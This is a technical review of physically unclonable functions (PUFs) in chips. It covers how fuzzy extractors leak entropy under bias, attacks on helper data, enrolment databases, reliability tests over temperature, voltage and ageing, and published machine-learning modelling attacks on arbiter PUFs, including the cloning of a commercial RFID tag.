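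Other designs make different trade-offs. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) describes a key generator that uses only very stable cells, so it needs only a simple code that corrects one error. *A Robust SRAM-PUF Key Generation Scheme Based on Polar Codes* (2017) cites an earlier design that tolerates 15% errors with only 1,536 cells and a failure rate of one in a million, but needs 13,952 bits of helper data. In *PUFKY*, Maes, Van Herrewege and Verbauwhede built a complete generator for ring oscillators, with a BCH decoder, and tested it on many FPGAs.

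### How bias weakens the key

In the seven-cell example, anyone who reads the helper data 0100110 can narrow the response to either 0100110, if the codeword was all zeros, or its opposite, 1011001, if it was all ones. If each cell is equally likely to start at 0 or 1, an attacker has only a 50% chance of guessing the right one. If the cells start at 1 more often than at 0, the second string is more likely, because it has four ones instead of three.

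For any code that encodes k bits as n, the helper data reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the response by at most n − k bits:

remaining min-entropy ≥ min-entropy of the response − (n − k).

The two codes together turn 131 bits into 1,785, so the helper data can reveal up to 1,654 bits. With perfectly random cells, 131 bits remain secret, enough for a 128-bit key. A slight bias, with 51.8% of independent cells starting at 1, lowers the min-entropy to about 0.95 bits per cell. The response then has only 1,696 bits of min-entropy, of which about 42 are guaranteed to remain secret. An attacker who tests a billion guesses a second could try 2⁴² possibilities in little more than an hour.

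The true loss is often smaller than the bound allows. Delvaux and colleagues worked out exactly how much min-entropy an n-fold repetition code leaves when a fraction B of independent cells start at 1:

−log₂ F((n − 1)/2; n, min(B, 1 − B)).

For seven cells and B = 0.518, the result is 0.893 bits per group, or 228 bits for the 255 groups. Subtracting the maximum the BCH code can leak, 255 − 131 = 124 bits, leaves about 104 bits, which is far better than 42 but still short of 128. Delvaux, Gu and colleagues later derived tighter bounds for larger codes, including BCH codes, and for cells correlated with their neighbours (*Efficient Fuzzy Extraction of PUF-Induced Secrets*, 2015).

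Real memories can be much more biased. *PUF for the Commons* (2023) reports that 59.6% of the bits in its SRAM were ones, which gives about 0.75 bits of min-entropy per cell. For the example design, the simple bound would then guarantee no entropy, and the tighter calculation only about 6 bits. The designers started with more random bits and used more cells, retaining 144 bits of entropy with 24 random bytes and five repetitions. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) reports a nearly balanced SRAM, with 49.87% ones.

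Adding cells works only for moderate bias. In *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs*, Maes, van der Leest and colleagues found that a generator with 52 bits of entropy to spare was secure only if between 41.8% and 58.2% of cells were ones. For stronger bias they recommend a method based on one by John von Neumann. The maker takes the cells in pairs, discards 00 and 11, and keeps the first bit of each 01 or 10. If the cells are independent and equally biased, 01 and 10 are equally likely, so the remaining bits are balanced. The helper data records which pairs to use. If 30% of cells are ones, getting 1,000 balanced bits reliably takes 5,334 cells. Keeping both bits of each pair reduces this to 2,794. The second bit is always the opposite of the first, so it adds no new information, but a repetition code would have revealed how the two bits are related anyway.

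Discarding unstable cells can make bias worse. Delvaux and colleagues show that if a memory is biased towards 1, its most stable cells are even more biased towards 1. An engineer who discards unstable cells must therefore measure the bias again afterwards.

The hash also uses up entropy if the designer wants a strict guarantee. According to Delvaux, a mathematically proven method of extracting a 128-bit key needs an input with at least 384 bits of min-entropy, nearly three times what the example design provides. Practical generators usually use an ordinary cryptographic hash function and assume that its output is as good as random. The example design also depends on that assumption.

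### Proving possession of the key

Once the chip can reproduce its key, identification works as it would with a stored key. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip reconstructs the key and computes a message authentication code, a short code derived from the key and the number. The verifier does the same computation with its own copy of the key and compares the two codes.

With a public-key signature, the verifier doesn't need a secret. The chip uses its PUF key as the starting value for generating a key pair, and at enrolment it releases only the public key. Later it signs the random number with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Generating the pair again at every use takes a lot of computation, so Delvaux also describes an alternative in which the maker chooses any key pair, encrypts the private key with the PUF key and stores the result in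 ordinary memory.

Decoding is the most demanding step, and some protocols for very small chips move it to the server. The chip takes a fresh reading and sends the server helper data computed from it. The server combines this with its enrolled copy to work out what the chip has just read, and both derive the same key. *Concealing Ketje* (Geltink, 2016) implemented such a protocol on an FPGA, where an authentication took 0.63 milliseconds. But the chip publishes new helper data every time, and if its cells are biased, each release can reveal a little more about the response. Delvaux and colleagues refuted an earlier claim that this kind of scheme could safely reuse a response. The server must also store responses, which is otherwise unnecessary in key extraction.

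### Tampering with helper data

Makers store helper data in ordinary memory, because if they had memory that attackers could neither read nor alter, they could store a key there instead. Designers therefore have to assume that an attacker can rewrite the helper data. Dodis and colleagues note that their security definitions don't cover this attack.

Designs that select stable cells are especially vulnerable. Their helper data lists the cells to use, and an attacker can replace one of these with an unused neighbour and watch whether the chip fails more often. If it doesn't, the two cells probably hold the same value. Delvaux and colleagues explain that an attacker who repeats this can work out which cells hold the same value, which leaves only two candidates for the whole response.

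The code-offset construction is harder to attack this way. Flipping one bit of the helper data has the same effect as an extra error in the reading, and the decoder usually corrects it. An attacker can estimate how noisy that cell is from the change in the failure rate, but only after many measurements. If the designer has left out the hash, the same flip changes one known bit of the key, and some ciphers are weak against an attacker who can compare closely related keys. Delvaux and colleagues also found that attackers could work out a response one block at a time if the code was nonlinear. The attack did not work on the linear codes in general use, including repetition and BCH codes.

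How much an attacker learns also depends on how the chip uses its key. If the chip answers challenges, its answers differ for each key, so the attacker can tell one altered key from another. If it uses the key only to check its own software at start-up, the attacker sees only whether the chip works.

Delvaux compares four published defences. In a scheme by Kevenaar's group, the chip stores a hash of the key and stops if the reconstructed key doesn't match. This catches errors, but the attacker can still see when the chip stops, which is enough for many attacks. Hiller's group made the key depend on the helper data by XORing the PUF secret with a hash of the helper data. If an attacker changes the helper data without disturbing the secret, the new key differs from the original in a known way.

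Boyen's group proposed a more thorough scheme, in which the chip limits the number of errors it will correct, checks a hash of the secret and the helper data together, and derives the key from both. With standard error correction, such as code-offset, the scheme is provably secure against attackers who only alter helper data and observe the results, provided the hash behaves like a random function. But the chip can run the check only after decoding, and by then an attacker may have recorded its power consumption while it processed the altered data.

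Only the scheme by Tuyls's group stops the chip from processing altered helper data. The maker signs the helper data at enrolment, and the chip verifies the signature before using the data. The chip needs enough circuitry to check signatures and a copy of the maker's public key that nobody can overwrite. A large processor that already verifies signed software at start-up needs little extra hardware for this, but it could be too expensive for a simple sensor tag.

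### Enrolment and the database

Delvaux and colleagues describe enrolment as a one-time step done in a secure place after manufacture, through an interface that the maker then destroys. For key extraction, the maker must destroy this interface because anyone who could still read the raw response could compute the key.

Reading an identity is generally faster and more reliable than writing one, according to Maes. However, key extraction also requires storing the helper data on the chip, in a separate memory or on a server.

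The company that runs the tester may not be the one whose name is on the chip. If the tester reads raw responses and computes the helper data, its operator could keep a copy of everything. *A Robust SRAM-PUF Key Generation Scheme Based on Polar Codes* points out that the syndrome construction, an alternative to code-offset, doesn't require the manufacturer to know the key. Its helper data consists of n − k parity checks on the response, which take 1,654 bits in the example design, compared with 1,785 for code-offset. The chip can compute them itself without a random codeword, so its raw response never has to reach the tester. Code-offset can offer the same protection if the chip has its own random number generator.

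A million 256-bit responses take up only 32 megabytes, so a thief could copy the whole database in seconds. The consequences depend on what the verifier has stored:

| Method | What the verifier stores | What a thief could do | How to recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching with a weak PUF | The enrolled response | Build devices that replay it | Enrol unused cells, if there are any |
| Matching with a strong PUF | Unused challenge-response pairs | Answer those challenges, and perhaps train a model on them | Bring the parts back and record new pairs |
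| Matching through a fuzzy extractor | Helper data and a hash of the key | Very little, if enough entropy remains | Usually unnecessary |
| Message authentication code | A copy of each chip's secret key | Impersonate any enrolled chip | Derive new keys from the same responses with a different hash |
| Public-key signature | Each chip's public key | Nothing that helps to impersonate a chip | Unnecessary |

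The third method comes from Dodis and colleagues, who designed it for fingerprints and passwords. The verifier takes a new reading, uses the helper data to reconstruct the key and compares the key's hash with the stored hash. The database no longer contains anything an attacker could usefully replay, but the part still reveals its response at every check. The method is therefore better suited to an inspector who measures the part directly than to a server that checks it over a network.

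With public-key signatures, the database need not be secret, but the verifier must still prevent unauthorised changes, such as an insider adding records for surplus chips. The maker can sign each record so that later changes can be detected, and can compare the number of enrolled chips with the number it ordered.

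## Testing reliability over temperature, voltage and years of use

The key generator in the previous section works reliably when 15% of its bits are wrong, but not when 20% are. Whoever chooses the error correction therefore needs to know the worst bit error rate a chip will reach in its working life. To find it, a qualification test has to age the chips and vary the temperature, the supply voltage and how fast the voltage rises at power-up.

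The number of chips matters as much as the range of conditions. If n chips all pass, the tester can be 95% confident only that the share of bad chips in production is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If all 16 chips in a test pass, the upper limit on the share of bad chips in production is 17% at 95% confidence. If all 217 chips in a larger test pass, the limit is 1.4%. To show that fewer than one chip in a thousand is bad, about 3,000 chips must pass without a failure. These limits assume that the tested chips are a random sample of production, so they don't apply to a handful of chips from a single wafer.

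### Temperature and voltage in SRAM

In *Comparative analysis of SRAM memories used as PUF primitives* (DATE 2012), Schrijen and van der Leest compared seven kinds of SRAM from processes between 180 and 65 nanometres. They took a reference reading of each memory at 20 °C, then switched it on repeatedly at −40, 20 and 80 °C and counted the bits that differed.

| Memory | Number tested | Average error at −40 °C | At 20 °C | At 80 °C | Highest error | Between-chip distance |
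| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cypress, 65 nm | 10 | 7.8% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 12.2% | 50.0% |
| Virage 32-bit, 90 nm | 34 | 14.8% | 2.9% | 6.5% | 19.6% | 49.7% |
| Virage 64-bit, 90 nm | 34 | 11.8% | 3.5% | 7.7% | 17.6% | 49.6% |
| Faraday, 130 nm | 40 | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 13.7% | 46.7% |
| Virage, 130 nm | 40 | 12.0% | 4.8% | 10.5% | 20.5% | 45.1% |
| Cypress, 150 nm | 8 | 6.7% | 3.5% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 49.9% |
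| IDT, 180 nm | 8 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 8.4% | 9.3% | 48.6% |

Error rates at room temperature were a poor predictor of error rates at other temperatures. The 32-bit Virage memory had one of the lowest error rates at 20 °C and the highest average at −40 °C. Cold caused more errors than heat in the five newer memories, and fewer in the two oldest. At the highest error rate in the table, 20.5%, the key generator from the previous section would fail about once in 370 attempts. Schrijen and van der Leest designed one that fails less than once in a billion attempts at a 21% error rate. It needs about a kilobyte of SRAM for a 128-bit key.

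Supply voltage had little effect. Raising or lowering it by 10% changed the average error by at most 0.2 percentage points, because the cells settle during the first half of the supply's rise to its final level. The speed of that rise is therefore more likely to cause errors, but Schrijen and van der Leest left it for later work, along with combinations of voltage and temperature. In *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs*, Masoumian, Maes and colleagues (2025) simulated rises lasting from 1 to 50 microseconds and found slightly fewer errors with slower ones. Their boards gave them too little control over the supply to check this on real chips.

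Even closely related chips can have different error rates when heated. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, tested 14 boards for each of two microcontrollers from the same STM32 family, both made on a 90-nanometre process. After enrolment at 25 °C, the average error at 50 °C was 5.35% for the F401RE and 7.72% for the F446RE. The worst reading from an F446RE had an error of 11.4%, while the F401RE rarely exceeded 6.5%.

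Zeinzinger and colleagues stress that the errors depend on how far the temperature has moved since enrolment, not on the temperature itself. If a chip will always start up warm, its maker may therefore do better to enrol it warm. They also describe a voltage problem that error-rate tests could miss. A brief dip in the supply voltage can reset the processor without clearing its SRAM. The software then reads leftover data instead of a start-up pattern, and the key fails completely.

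### Ring oscillators and commercial tags

For *A Large Scale Characterization of RO-PUF*, Maiti, Casarona and colleagues measured 125 FPGAs, using the identical boards that computer engineering students at Virginia Tech had to buy for their courses. They put 512 ring oscillators on each chip and compared neighbours to get 511 bits. Under normal conditions, an average of 0.86% of the bits differed from the reference in any one reading, but 5.36% flipped at least once over 100 readings. The first figure helps a designer choose the error correction, while the second matters if the designer wants to discard every unstable bit.

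Unlike SRAM cells at start-up, ring oscillators run at the full supply voltage and are sensitive to changes in it. In tests on five of the 125 chips, lowering the supply voltage by 20% raised the error rate to as much as 15%. Between 25% and 33% of the bits flipped at least once as the voltage varied by 20% either way, compared with 8% to 10% as the temperature varied from 35 to 65 °C. These figures determine how much error correction the design needs, but they come from only five chips.

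Hesselbarth, Wilde and colleagues, in *Large Scale RO PUF Analysis over Slice Type, Evaluation Time and Temperature*, built a larger data set from newer, 28-nanometre FPGAs. They measured 6,592 oscillators on each of 217 chips at room temperature, and on 50 chips in steps from 5 to 55 °C. To estimate errors outside that range, they reasoned as follows. Two oscillators differ in frequency at enrolment, and they also respond to heat at slightly different rates. If the slower one gains on the faster one as the chip warms, it eventually overtakes it and the bit flips. When both differences follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs that flip after a temperature change ΔT is

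(1/π) arctan(ΔT × σ_θ / σ_f),

where σ_f is the spread of the frequencies and σ_θ the spread of their rates of change with temperature. For the least stable type of oscillator, σ_f was 4,882 kilohertz and σ_θ was 9 kilohertz per degree. A change of 60 degrees then flips 3.5% of the bits, and a change of 100 degrees flips 5.8%. These estimates leave out noise, supply voltage and age.

Verayo sold PUF chips that Toppan Printing built into radio-frequency tags for checking whether goods are genuine. A tag draws its power from the reader's radio field, which is less steady than a laboratory supply. In *Performance Evaluation of the First Commercial PUF-embedded RFID*, Kang, Hori and Satoh sent 100 challenges to each of ten tags, ten times each, at −45, 15, 85 and 95 °C. A tag's answers to the same challenge never differed by more than 58 bits, while its answers to different challenges differed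 by at least 87 bits. Answers from different tags were also clearly distinguishable, so a suitable threshold would have produced no errors.

Kang and colleagues worked at AIST, a Japanese national research institute, but Toppan helped them collect the data. None of the ten tags failed, but a sample that small is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and the test did not cover ageing. Verayo's tags gave steady answers but were later cloned using machine learning.

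### Chips that resemble one another

The populations above also show how much the chips differ from one another. A between-chip distance below 50% can arise because cells everywhere lean towards one value, or because particular positions tend to hold the same value on every chip. Comparing the measured distance with 2B(1 − B) can distinguish these causes. This is the fraction of bits that will differ between two chips if a fraction B of independent cells start at 1 and position makes no difference.

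In a long-term test of Arduino boards, covered below, 62.7% of the cells started at 1. The formula gives a distance of 46.8%, the same as the testers measured, so the general bias explains the whole shortfall. In the 130-nanometre Virage memory, only 50.1% of the cells started at 1, but the distance was still 45.1%. Some positions must therefore favour the same value on many chips, and an attacker could learn which by measuring other chips of the same type.

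The spread of the distances supports the same conclusion. The previous section's formula for the effective number of independent bits gives about 470 for the Virage memory's 14,000 cells. Schrijen and van der Leest also ran the patterns through a compression program, a common test of randomness, which shortened them by only 0.7%. But such a program looks for repetition within a pattern, so it can easily miss a pattern that repeats from chip to chip.

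Maiti and colleagues found a similar effect in ring oscillators. Their average between-chip distance was 47.31%, but one bit was 1 on 121 of the 125 chips. The most predictable bits came at regular intervals, from two edges of the oscillator array that lay near memory blocks. They suspected uneven power distribution there. They would have had little chance of noticing this with only a few chips.

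Hesselbarth and colleagues mapped such effects using 6,592 oscillators per chip. Oscillators beside the clock lines ran about 20 megahertz slower than the others, and those near a busy processor ran about 10 megahertz slower. The type of logic block made a difference of about 5 megahertz. Random variation within a chip had a standard deviation of just under 5 megahertz. Comparing an oscillator beside a clock line with one elsewhere would therefore give the same answer on more than 99% of chips. Comparing oscillators in different types of logic block would give the same answer on about three chips in four.

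The usual precaution is to compare only neighbouring oscillators with identical wiring. *Statistic-Based Security Analysis of Ring Oscillator PUFs* (2019) examined 512 oscillators on each of 193 FPGAs and found that average frequency and correlation varied in patterns across the chip. When it compared adjacent oscillators, the remaining correlation was too small for its method to predict the bits. Hesselbarth and colleagues add that oscillators in the same row respond more similarly to heat, so pairing them within rows should also reduce errors.

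### Why a stored value wears away

A transistor that stays switched on gradually needs a higher voltage to switch on again. This effect, called bias temperature instability, speeds up with heat and especially with higher voltage. In an SRAM cell, it mainly affects the two transistors that connect the inverter outputs to the supply.

Suppose the cell's two competing transistors have threshold voltages of 400 and 430 millivolts. The 400-millivolt transistor turns on first at start-up and so decides the cell's value. While the cell stores that value, this transistor stays on and ages while the other is off, which narrows the gap between their thresholds. If the lower threshold rises to 425 millivolts, the gap shrinks from 30 millivolts to 5, and noise can then make the cell start up with either value.

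The ageing is partly self-limiting, because once the cell starts in the opposite state about half the time, both transistors age at a similar rate. Some of the ageing also disappears when the power is off.

Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, measured the effect at normal voltage and room temperature. From February 2017 to February 2019, they switched 16 Arduino boards on and off every 5.4 seconds and collected about 175 million readings of the first kilobyte of SRAM. For each month, they compared 1,000 consecutive readings from each board with that board's first reading. The average share of differing bits rose from 2.49% to 2.97%, a relative increase of 19.3%. The share of cells that gave the same value in all 1,000 readings fell from 85.9% to 83.7%. Most of the change came in the first year, and the between-chip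 distance stayed the same.

An earlier accelerated test, which used high temperature and voltage on 65-nanometre chips, had shown an increase from 5.3% to 7.2% for an equivalent period. Wang and colleagues conclude that accelerated tests exaggerate ageing. They may be right, but the two tests used different chips, which may explain some of the difference. The Arduino boards were also off 30% of the time, unlike a server that runs for months without a break. *A Reliable PUF in a Dual Function SRAM* (Mispan, Duan and colleagues, 2019) cites even higher error rates of up to 8% at 65 nanometres and 14% at 90 nanometres after four to five years.

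Ageing can affect some cells much more than the average error rate suggests. Santana-Andreo, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability improvement of SRAM PUFs based on a detailed experimental study*, aged 832 cells for 10,000 seconds at 2.5 volts, about twice the normal supply, while each held its preferred value. The average error rose from 0.78% to 7.93%, then fell to 5.50% after a day and a half without power and 5.33% after two weeks. Much of the remaining error came from a few cells that had reversed completely and now always started at the wrong value, so repeating the reading doesn't help with them.

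Santana-Andreo and colleagues also tested individual transistors to find out why some cells never recovered. Transistors also age while switched off if there is a high voltage across them. This lowers the threshold voltage of the type that connects to the supply, so the gap in the example above closes from both sides. The change was about as large as that from bias temperature instability, but much more of it was permanent.

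### Newer processes

Masoumian and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and the chip-design company Synopsys studied 14-nanometre chips with FinFETs, transistors whose channel is a raised fin. They kept two commercial boards at 75 °C for 18 weeks, which they equate to about half a year of normal use, and read two memories on each board at room temperature. The error rate rose from between 4% and 6% to just under 13%.

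The paper compares its increase of 1% to 1.2% a month with 0.74% a month in the Arduino test, but the first figure is in percentage points and the second is relative to the starting value. Errors on the Arduino boards rose by 0.02 percentage points a month, so errors in the FinFET memories grew at least 50 times as fast.

The paper also extrapolates its monthly increase linearly to at least 36 percentage points in three years, which is probably too pessimistic. In its ageing model, the threshold shift grows with the fourth root of time, so the shift after three years is only about 1.6 times the shift after six months. If errors grew in proportion, the total would be 17% or 18%. The paper's simulation of about three years gives 17.5%. Even these lower figures exceed the 15% for which the key generator in the previous section was designed, before adding any errors from temperature.

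Masoumian and colleagues also cite a 2017 comparison by Narasimham's group, which found that ageing had a larger effect on 16-nanometre FinFET memories than on 28-nanometre memories with conventional flat transistors. The evidence so far suggests that ageing gets worse in newer processes, but that evidence comes from very few designs.

### Choosing cells that will last

One remedy is to use only the most strongly biased cells. Of the 788 cells that made no errors at the start of Santana-Andreo's test, 91 became unstable under stress, so checking that a new cell always gives the same value isn't enough. Santana-Andreo's group instead measured the strength of each cell's bias by storing a 1, lowering the supply voltage until the cell lost it, and then doing the same with a 0. A strongly biased cell keeps the value it is biased toward however far the supply voltage falls, but loses the other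 value early.

Of the 832 cells, 223 lost the unwanted value at 180 millivolts or more, and none of these made an error before, during or after recovery. However, the group chose the 180-millivolt limit after seeing how the same cells aged, so the limit still needs to be tested on fresh chips. Selecting cells can also increase bias, as explained in the previous section.

A short ageing test gives little assurance about such a selection. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* checked its chosen cells at 40 to 80 °C but aged them for only five hours. At one of the selection limits tested, those five hours flipped up to two bits in a block, and the paper's error-correcting code can correct only one per block.

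Mispan and colleagues looked for cells that age evenly in memory that programs also use. They simulated 16 programs on an ARM processor and found that some bit positions in the instruction cache hold 1 about half the time, whichever program is running. Both sides of those cells therefore age at a similar rate, and the original mismatch between them remains. In the simulation, choosing such positions reduced the predicted error after five years from 14.18% to 5.58% and made the error-correction circuit about six times smaller. The data cache was less suitable because its contents depended too much on the program.

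### Storing the opposite value

Storing the opposite of a cell's preferred value should strengthen the cell if storing the preferred value weakens it. After each reading, the chip can write the inverse of the enrolled pattern into the memory, which ages the slower of each cell's two competing transistors. In the FinFET chips, this lowered the error rate below its starting level. In the three-year simulation, it reduced the error from 17.5% to 4.5%.

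The chip should correct errors in the reading before inverting the pattern. Otherwise, a cell that started at the wrong value will age in the wrong direction.

This needs almost no extra circuitry, but it requires memory that the chip doesn't use for anything else. It also leaves the secret in memory in inverted form, so an attacker who can read the memory can invert it back. A designer who finds that risk unacceptable could give the PUF its own small memory and switch that memory off after each reading. Its transistors should hardly age without a voltage across them.

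### Ageing the circuit on purpose

A third remedy is to age the circuit once in the factory, in the direction that strengthens each bit. Baking an SRAM while it holds the opposite of its preferred power-up values can do this, but it takes more than 20 hours and ages the whole chip, and the effect partly wears off. Bhargava and Mai, in *A High Reliability PUF Using Hot Carrier Injection Based Response Reinforcement*, used a faster method. Their PUF consists of sense amplifiers, circuits that normally detect which of two voltages is higher. When the two voltages are equal, each amplifier's output depends on a mismatch between its transistors. The circuit identifies the weaker transistor and passes a large current through it at about 3 volts, which traps electrons in its oxide and makes it permanently weaker.

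The tests covered 1,600 amplifiers on a 65-nanometre chip, at temperatures from −20 to 85 °C and supply voltages up to 20% above or below normal. The table gives the highest error rate for each total stress time.

| Stress time | Worst error rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 20.3% |
| 1 second | 13.5% |
| 5 seconds | 4.0% |
| 25 seconds | 0.43% |
| 125 seconds | 0% |

A further 125,000 readings in the most difficult conditions, low voltage and low temperature, produced no errors either. The drawbacks are that each bit takes up about 20 times the area of an SRAM cell and that the bits are biased, with 61% to 64% of them ones in the three chips measured. The amplifiers already favoured one side before the stress, so the stress didn't cause this bias.

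Bhargava and Mai then kept one stressed chip at 100 °C and 1.5 times its normal voltage for 93 hours, and its reliability did not noticeably change. They equate this to 1.7 years of use. The formula that Masoumian and colleagues use to convert accelerated ageing into normal ageing would give 5.7 years for the same test. Both figures could be right, since the two teams studied different processes, but a buyer should ask how a supplier converted test hours into years of use.

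### Makers' claims and independent tests

Employees of the PUF vendor Intrinsic-ID wrote both the comparison of seven memories and the report on the Arduino boards. Two of them, Maes and Schrijen, had moved to Synopsys by the time they worked on the FinFET study. They published some unflattering results, including the 20.5% error rate, which is higher than any that Zeinzinger's university group measured over a narrower temperature range. Their commercial interest is more reason to be cautious about their conclusions than their measurements. Those conclusions include the claims that every tested memory is suitable for a PUF and that accelerated tests overstate ageing.

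PUFsecurity's claim that its oxide-breakdown design has a bit error rate of zero is harder to assess, because none of the tests above covered that product and a test can only put an upper limit on an error rate. For example, Bhargava and Mai's 125,000 error-free readings of 1,600 bits support an error rate below about 1.5 per 100 million bit readings with 95% confidence, for that chip in those conditions. A buyer can ask a vendor how many chips it tested, how many readings it took and under what conditions.

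### What is missing for large processors

Data-centre GPUs run hot for years and are made on processes finer than 14 nanometres. The closest evidence here is the Delft test, which covered two boards, a temperature of 75 °C and the equivalent of half a year of use. Two boards are too few to show how much chips vary, and none of these studies aged a large processor under its normal workload.

Such a test would have to read the chip straight after use as well as after it has cooled and rested. The Delft team let its chips return to room temperature before each reading, but a server may restart while still hot. Santana-Andreo's cells made fewer errors once they had rested, so a laboratory that lets its chips rest will underestimate the errors after a sudden restart. The test would also have to vary conditions together. Bhargava and Mai's unstressed amplifiers had a worst error rate of 3.8% when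 only temperature varied, 16.5% when only voltage varied and 20.3% when both did.

The effect of a PUF's position on the chip is also unknown. On Hesselbarth's FPGAs, a single small processor slowed the oscillators around it, and a GPU has far more logic switching at once, with a load that changes from moment to moment. A useful qualification test would therefore run hundreds of finished processors at their rated power for years, or under a well-supported accelerated equivalent, and record results for the worst chip as well as the average. Fingerprints taken from a GPU's own computations would need a separate test, because they depend on different circuits.

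## Testing challenge-response schemes against machine learning

A strong PUF can pass every reliability test and still be easy to imitate. In a modelling attack, someone who holds the chip, or eavesdrops while a verifier checks it, collects challenge-response pairs and uses them to train a program to predict the responses to new challenges. A cheap device running that program can then pass authentication in the chip's place.

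The program's predictions don't have to be perfect, because the verifier tolerates noise. In the earlier matching example, the verifier accepted 256-bit responses with up to 64 wrong bits. If the errors are independent, a program that gets 80% of bits right passes that check 98% of the time, and one that gets 75% right passes about half the time. *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* (Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues, 2013) therefore counts an attack on a real chip as successful if the program predicts the responses more accurately than the chip repeats them over the temperatures, voltages and years of its intended use.

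### Why an arbiter PUF can be learned

Each answer from an arbiter PUF is the sign of a weighted sum of hidden delays. It doesn't reveal the delays, but it does reveal whether that sum is above or below zero. The three-stage example chip answered −1 to both (+1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, −1). An attacker who knows the design but not the weights can write these answers as

w₁ + w₂ − w₃ < 0

−w₁ + w₂ − w₃ < 0.

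Adding the two lines gives w₂ < w₃, and together they imply that w₃ − w₂ > |w₁|.

A 64-stage design has 65 weights, so every possible chip is a point in 65-dimensional space, and each answer rules out all the points on one side of a plane. After several hundred answers, the remaining region is so narrow that almost any point in it predicts most of the other answers. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights in picoseconds, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change any answer.

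Noise makes some of the inequalities false, so attackers usually look for the best fit instead of an exact solution. A common method is logistic regression, which starts with guessed weights, calculates how probable they make each observed answer, and adjusts them to make the whole set of answers more probable. The attacker then tests the fitted weights on challenge-response pairs that were left out of the fitting.

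Very little data is enough to model an arbiter PUF. Hospodar and colleagues modelled arbiter PUFs on 65-nanometre chips to 90% accuracy from 500 challenge-response pairs. A chip that sends 256 response bits per authentication reveals more than 500 pairs in two authentications.

### Learning from the answers alone

Rührmair's group published simulated attacks on several designs in 2010 and added tests on real chips in 2013. For the later tests, they collected 200,000 challenge-response pairs from each of ten arbiter PUFs on FPGAs and ten on custom 45-nanometre chips, using the majority result of five readings for each challenge. The training times below are for a single processor core.

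| Design | Data | Pairs | Accuracy | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbiter, 64 stages | Simulated | 640 | 95% | 0.01 seconds |
| Arbiter, 64 stages | Real chips | 650 | Over 95% | About 0.1 seconds |
| Arbiter, 64 stages | Real chips | 6,500 | Over 99% | About 0.8 seconds |
| XOR of 4 arbiters, 64 stages | Simulated | 12,000 | 99% | 4 minutes |
| XOR of 5 arbiters, 64 stages | Simulated | 80,000 | 99% | 2 hours |
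| XOR of 5 arbiters, 64 stages | Real chips | 78,000 | Over 99% | 18 to 39 minutes |
| XOR of 6 arbiters, 64 stages | Simulated | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours |
| Lightweight PUF, 5 arbiters, 128 stages | Simulated | 1,000,000 | 99% | 267 days |
| Feed-forward arbiter, 8 loops, 64 stages | Simulated | 50,000 | 99.5% (best of 40 attempts) | 47 minutes per attempt |

For a single arbiter PUF with k stages, the number of pairs needed to bring the prediction error down to ε was roughly

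0.5 × (k + 1)/ε.

For 64 stages and a 5% error, this estimate gives 650 challenge-response pairs, which matches the tests on real chips. The estimate is less accurate at errors of around 1%, where small departures from the linear model start to matter.

A Lightweight PUF is a variant of the XOR PUF in which each arbiter receives a different version of the challenge. Its 267 days of training can easily be split among processors, so a hundred cores would finish in under three days.

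In a feed-forward PUF, an extra arbiter partway along the tracks compares the signals, and its output sets a switch further on. Logistic regression needs a formula that changes smoothly with the weights, and this design generally doesn't have one. Rührmair's group instead used an evolution strategy, which generates many random sets of weights, keeps those that best reproduce the known answers, varies them at random and repeats the process.

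Ring oscillators are even easier to model if a chip openly reveals which of two loops is faster. An attacker who can choose the comparisons can sort the loops by speed. With 256 loops there are 32,640 possible comparisons, but a standard sorting method needs fewer than 1,800 of them to predict the rest. An eavesdropper who can't choose the comparisons needs about 14,000 random ones to reach 99% accuracy.

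XOR PUFs were the main exception to this run of successes. Training on them often settles on wrong weights and has to restart. The expected number of restarts grows with the number of distinct terms once the brackets are multiplied out. For 64 stages, four arbiters produce about 680,000 terms and eight produce about five billion. *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (Becker, 2015) gives figures from a study with Tobisch that took logistic regression further. The method needed 12,000 pairs for four arbiters, 750,000 for six, 50 million for eight and 350 million for nine. Each additional arbiter multiplied the requirement by about 7 to 10.

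Noise in the training data slowed these attacks but didn't stop them. When Rührmair's group flipped 10% of the answers from a simulated XOR PUF with four 128-stage arbiters, training on 24,000 pairs failed, but 200,000 pairs gave an average accuracy of about 94%. In 2010 they still considered eight 512-stage arbiters out of reach, and recommended adding stages because this didn't make the output less stable.

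### Cloning a commercial tag

Becker then attacked a commercial radio-frequency tag that costs a few cents in bulk and comes as a smartcard, sticker, wristband or label for metal surfaces. Its seller proposed it for protecting medicines and luxury goods, and for access control and payment. Becker does not name the chip's maker, so the paper alone is not enough to confirm that these were the Verayo tags described in the previous section.

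The verifier sends the tag a 64-bit challenge, which a shift register expands into a series of further challenges. For each one, the tag shuffles the bits into four versions, runs all four through the same 64-stage arbiter PUF and combines the answers with XOR. It returns 256 bits in total.

The tag supports offline checks in an unusual way. The maker works out each PUF's delays in the factory, encrypts them and stores them on the tag. A verifier with the key decrypts the delays, calculates the expected response and compares it with the tag's actual response. This requires no database, but every verifier holds enough information to make a software clone of every tag it reads.

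The design was also easy to discover, because the seller's program for testing the tags had to contain the formula for predicting their answers. Becker reverse-engineered the program and recovered all the details of the circuit without opening a chip.

One exchange with a tag took 53 milliseconds, or 43 when the reader let the tag continue from its last internal state instead of sending a new challenge. Four exchanges supplied 1,024 challenge-response pairs in 172 milliseconds. Logistic regression on a laptop then took about 40 seconds and predicted responses with an average accuracy of 85.8%. The tags themselves reproduced only 87.5% of their responses. The attack worked on all ten tags that Becker tried.

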